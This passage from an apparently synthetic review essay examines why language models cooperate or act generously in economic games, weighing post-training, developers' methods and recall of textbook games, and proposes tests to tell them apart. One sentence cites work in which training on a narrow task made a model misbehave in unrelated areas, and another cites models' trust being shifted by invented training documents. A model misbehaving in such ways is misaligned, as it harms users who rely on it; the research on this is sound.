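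These findings all come from one model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not work out how the features interact, so the features may only partly explain the choice.

### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to test whether post-training produces cooperation or generosity is to have a model play the same games before and after it. None of the main studies of economic games did this. Jung and colleagues compared chat models with reasoning models, but these came from different families, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with pretrained models among their study's limitations.

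The nearest result comes from moral dilemmas. Affonso reports that Cheung and colleagues (2025) found stronger biases in models trained on human feedback than in the same kind of model before that training. One was a preference for doing nothing, which reached 45 percentage points in models and 5 in people. Post-training can evidently change choices a lot, although presumably nobody set out to train this bias.

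A pretrained model is hard to test because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Aher and colleagues' method can get around this by having the model continue the record of an experiment, so researchers can give it the same record before and after post-training. Ai2 publishes versions of its open Olmo models from each stage of training, so the comparison can be made at more than one point. The sparse-autoencoder study could be extended in the same way, because Meta also released the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the same features already separated generous from selfish players in that version, post-training would not have created them.

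Several experiments have deliberately trained models to cooperate. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, on a small open model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward, modelled on duty-based ethics, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Another, modelled on utilitarianism, was the combined points of both players. The training could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the learned strategies carried over to other two-player games.

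A player rewarded for the pair's combined payoff should always cooperate, even with someone who never does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. The duty-based reward does not penalise defecting on a defector, so a player trained on it could end up playing tit-for-tat. Only the tit-for-tat player would be a reciprocator, though both would look cooperative with a partner who cooperates.

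Other training has also changed models' behaviour beyond the task they were trained on. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of one game, and it cooperated more in another. Kumar and colleagues changed how far models trusted people by training the models on invented documents. Affonso cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task caused misbehaviour in unrelated areas. A developer could therefore change how a model plays economic games without training it on one.

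Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion, β. They trained it until the gap between the scores of its two answers matched the gap that their formula gives for that β. One version had a target of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On menus that the model had not seen in training, the measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors imply that both lie just outside. The misses are small, at about 13% and 1%.

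Training also made the model more consistent. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, the untrained model scored 0.84 out of 1 for treating them alike, and both trained versions scored about 0.99. A preference can therefore pass tests of stability even if it is recent, narrow and deliberately trained. Buchanan and Foster tested the new attitude only on portfolios, so it is unknown whether the attitude would affect other behaviour, such as how much the model sends in the trust game.

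These experiments show that training can produce such behaviour, but the evidence on whether it did so in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is weaker.

### What developers train for

Affonso bases his case on differences between developers. Besides cooperation rates, he compared the vocabulary of 41,520 explanations the models wrote while playing. He scored each model from −1 to 1, where a high score means its wording was closer to that of its own developer's models than to that of other developers' models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while OpenAI's averaged about −0.60 and were closer to other developers' models than to one another. He suggests that Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, gives its models more consistent behaviour than other developers' methods do, but says that observational data cannot identify the cause.

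The analysis counts words, so a shared writing style would produce the same result as a shared approach to games. All six Claude entries come from versions 4.5 and 4.6, and two are the same model with and without extended thinking, whereas OpenAI's eight range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4. Closely related models would probably resemble one another more, whatever the training method.

Differences among the Claude models also count against a simple link between constitutional AI and how a model plays. Anthropic published the method in 2022 and used it for Claude 2, which mostly defected in Akata and colleagues' games, whereas Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat. If the same broad method can produce both, the method alone explains little about a model's play. OpenAI's models differ almost as much from one another, so the details of each training run probably matter more than the broad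 method.

Developers' stated training aims don't settle whether models learn this behaviour as a disposition in training. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* introduced a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from a model's judgements of which answers follow the principles better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, an OpenAI paper from the same year, describes learning from people's rankings of answers. The stated aims are harmlessness and following instructions, and neither title mentions fairness or cooperation between players.

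Either aim could still affect play indirectly. Someone ranking answers might mark down a reply that keeps all the money, and a model might then learn that equal shares are the acceptable answer. Affonso describes the cooperative tendencies as "neither deliberately designed nor currently monitored", which fits a side effect of training better than a training goal.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that models have many preferences that training objectives do not explain. Models were more likely to choose the short version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one, such as writing metaphors. This gap was wider in more capable models, although users often want models for tedious work. Nearly every model also preferred abstract, reflective questions to questions people had asked on Quora.

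That second result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers made the reflective questions by letting models write freely and then working out what questions would lead to such texts. The models may have picked the questions whose answers they were most likely to write anyway. Without a pretrained model for comparison, it is also unclear whether a preference that no developer intended came from the pretraining text, post-training or both.

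The twenty models also ranked question types similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. This suggests a cause that developers share, such as similar training text or similar post-training. The models' cooperation rates differ enormously, which suggests that cooperation depends on something that varies between developers. These results indirectly support Affonso's view that general text shapes reasoning and each developer's later training shapes cooperation. But developers also use different text and build models of different sizes, and either could explain the differences in cooperation.

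### Recall of published games

A model may also play as it does because its training data described the game. Textbooks, lecture notes and research papers often describe games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, along with the theoretical solution and the results from human subjects. A model that recognises the game can reproduce the solution or the human results without weighing anyone's payoff.

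Some results look learned in training, such as GPT-4o's minimum acceptable offer of exactly $1 and GPT-4.1's near-human forecast of what trustees repay. o1-mini also treated a ten-round trust game as a one-shot game, as one would expect from a model that applies the standard analysis where it doesn't fit.

Recall alone does not easily explain the differences between models. Developers train on much of the same public text, and models do play alike in coordination games, where Affonso found scores between 0.62 and 0.85 for all 25 models, but they play very differently in cooperation games. One possible explanation is that all the models learned both the textbook prediction and the human results from their training text, and that post-training affects which of them a model acts on. On this account, GPT-5 Nano follows the textbook prediction and Claude Opus 4.6 follows the reciprocating human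 player, and each has a real tendency even though its content comes from the training text.

The portfolio and task experiments give some evidence against recall as a general explanation. Buchanan and Foster used 170 portfolios, which can form 14,365 pairs, and no text lists the right choice for each pair. The models still ranked the portfolios consistently, so they must have applied some general rule. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues make a similar point about their tasks, whose right answers are far from obvious. But neither experiment involves fairness, and the published answers are for fairness games.

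Researchers can separate recall from preference by changing a game so that the two lead to different choices. Giving the recipient in the dictator game a starting sum does this, and so do two changes to the prisoner's dilemma.

| Change to the game | A player choosing by the payoffs | A player repeating the familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prisoner's dilemma story, but the payoffs make cooperating better whatever the other player does | Cooperates | Defects, if it follows the textbook |
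| Usual payoffs, but an unfamiliar story | Plays as in the usual version | Plays differently, or inconsistently |

The first change only rearranges the usual payoffs. Mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points and mutual defection earns 0. When only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 1. Cooperating then earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Even a selfish player should cooperate, so a model that defects and talks about the dilemma is reciting a memorized answer to the usual game.

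The unfamiliar story could be about two beekeepers who each decide whether to pay for a mite treatment that mostly protects the other's hives. Affonso's random letters disguise the game less well, because they leave the payoffs and the rules in their usual form.

Disguising a game with a new story also changes its social meaning, and people respond to that too. A model that cooperates as a beekeeper but defects as a prisoner may be responding to the relationship between neighbours rather than relying on memory. Researchers could use many stories and ask the model afterwards, in a separate request, which game it thinks each story describes. If it cooperates equally often whether or not it recognises the game, recall is an unlikely cause.
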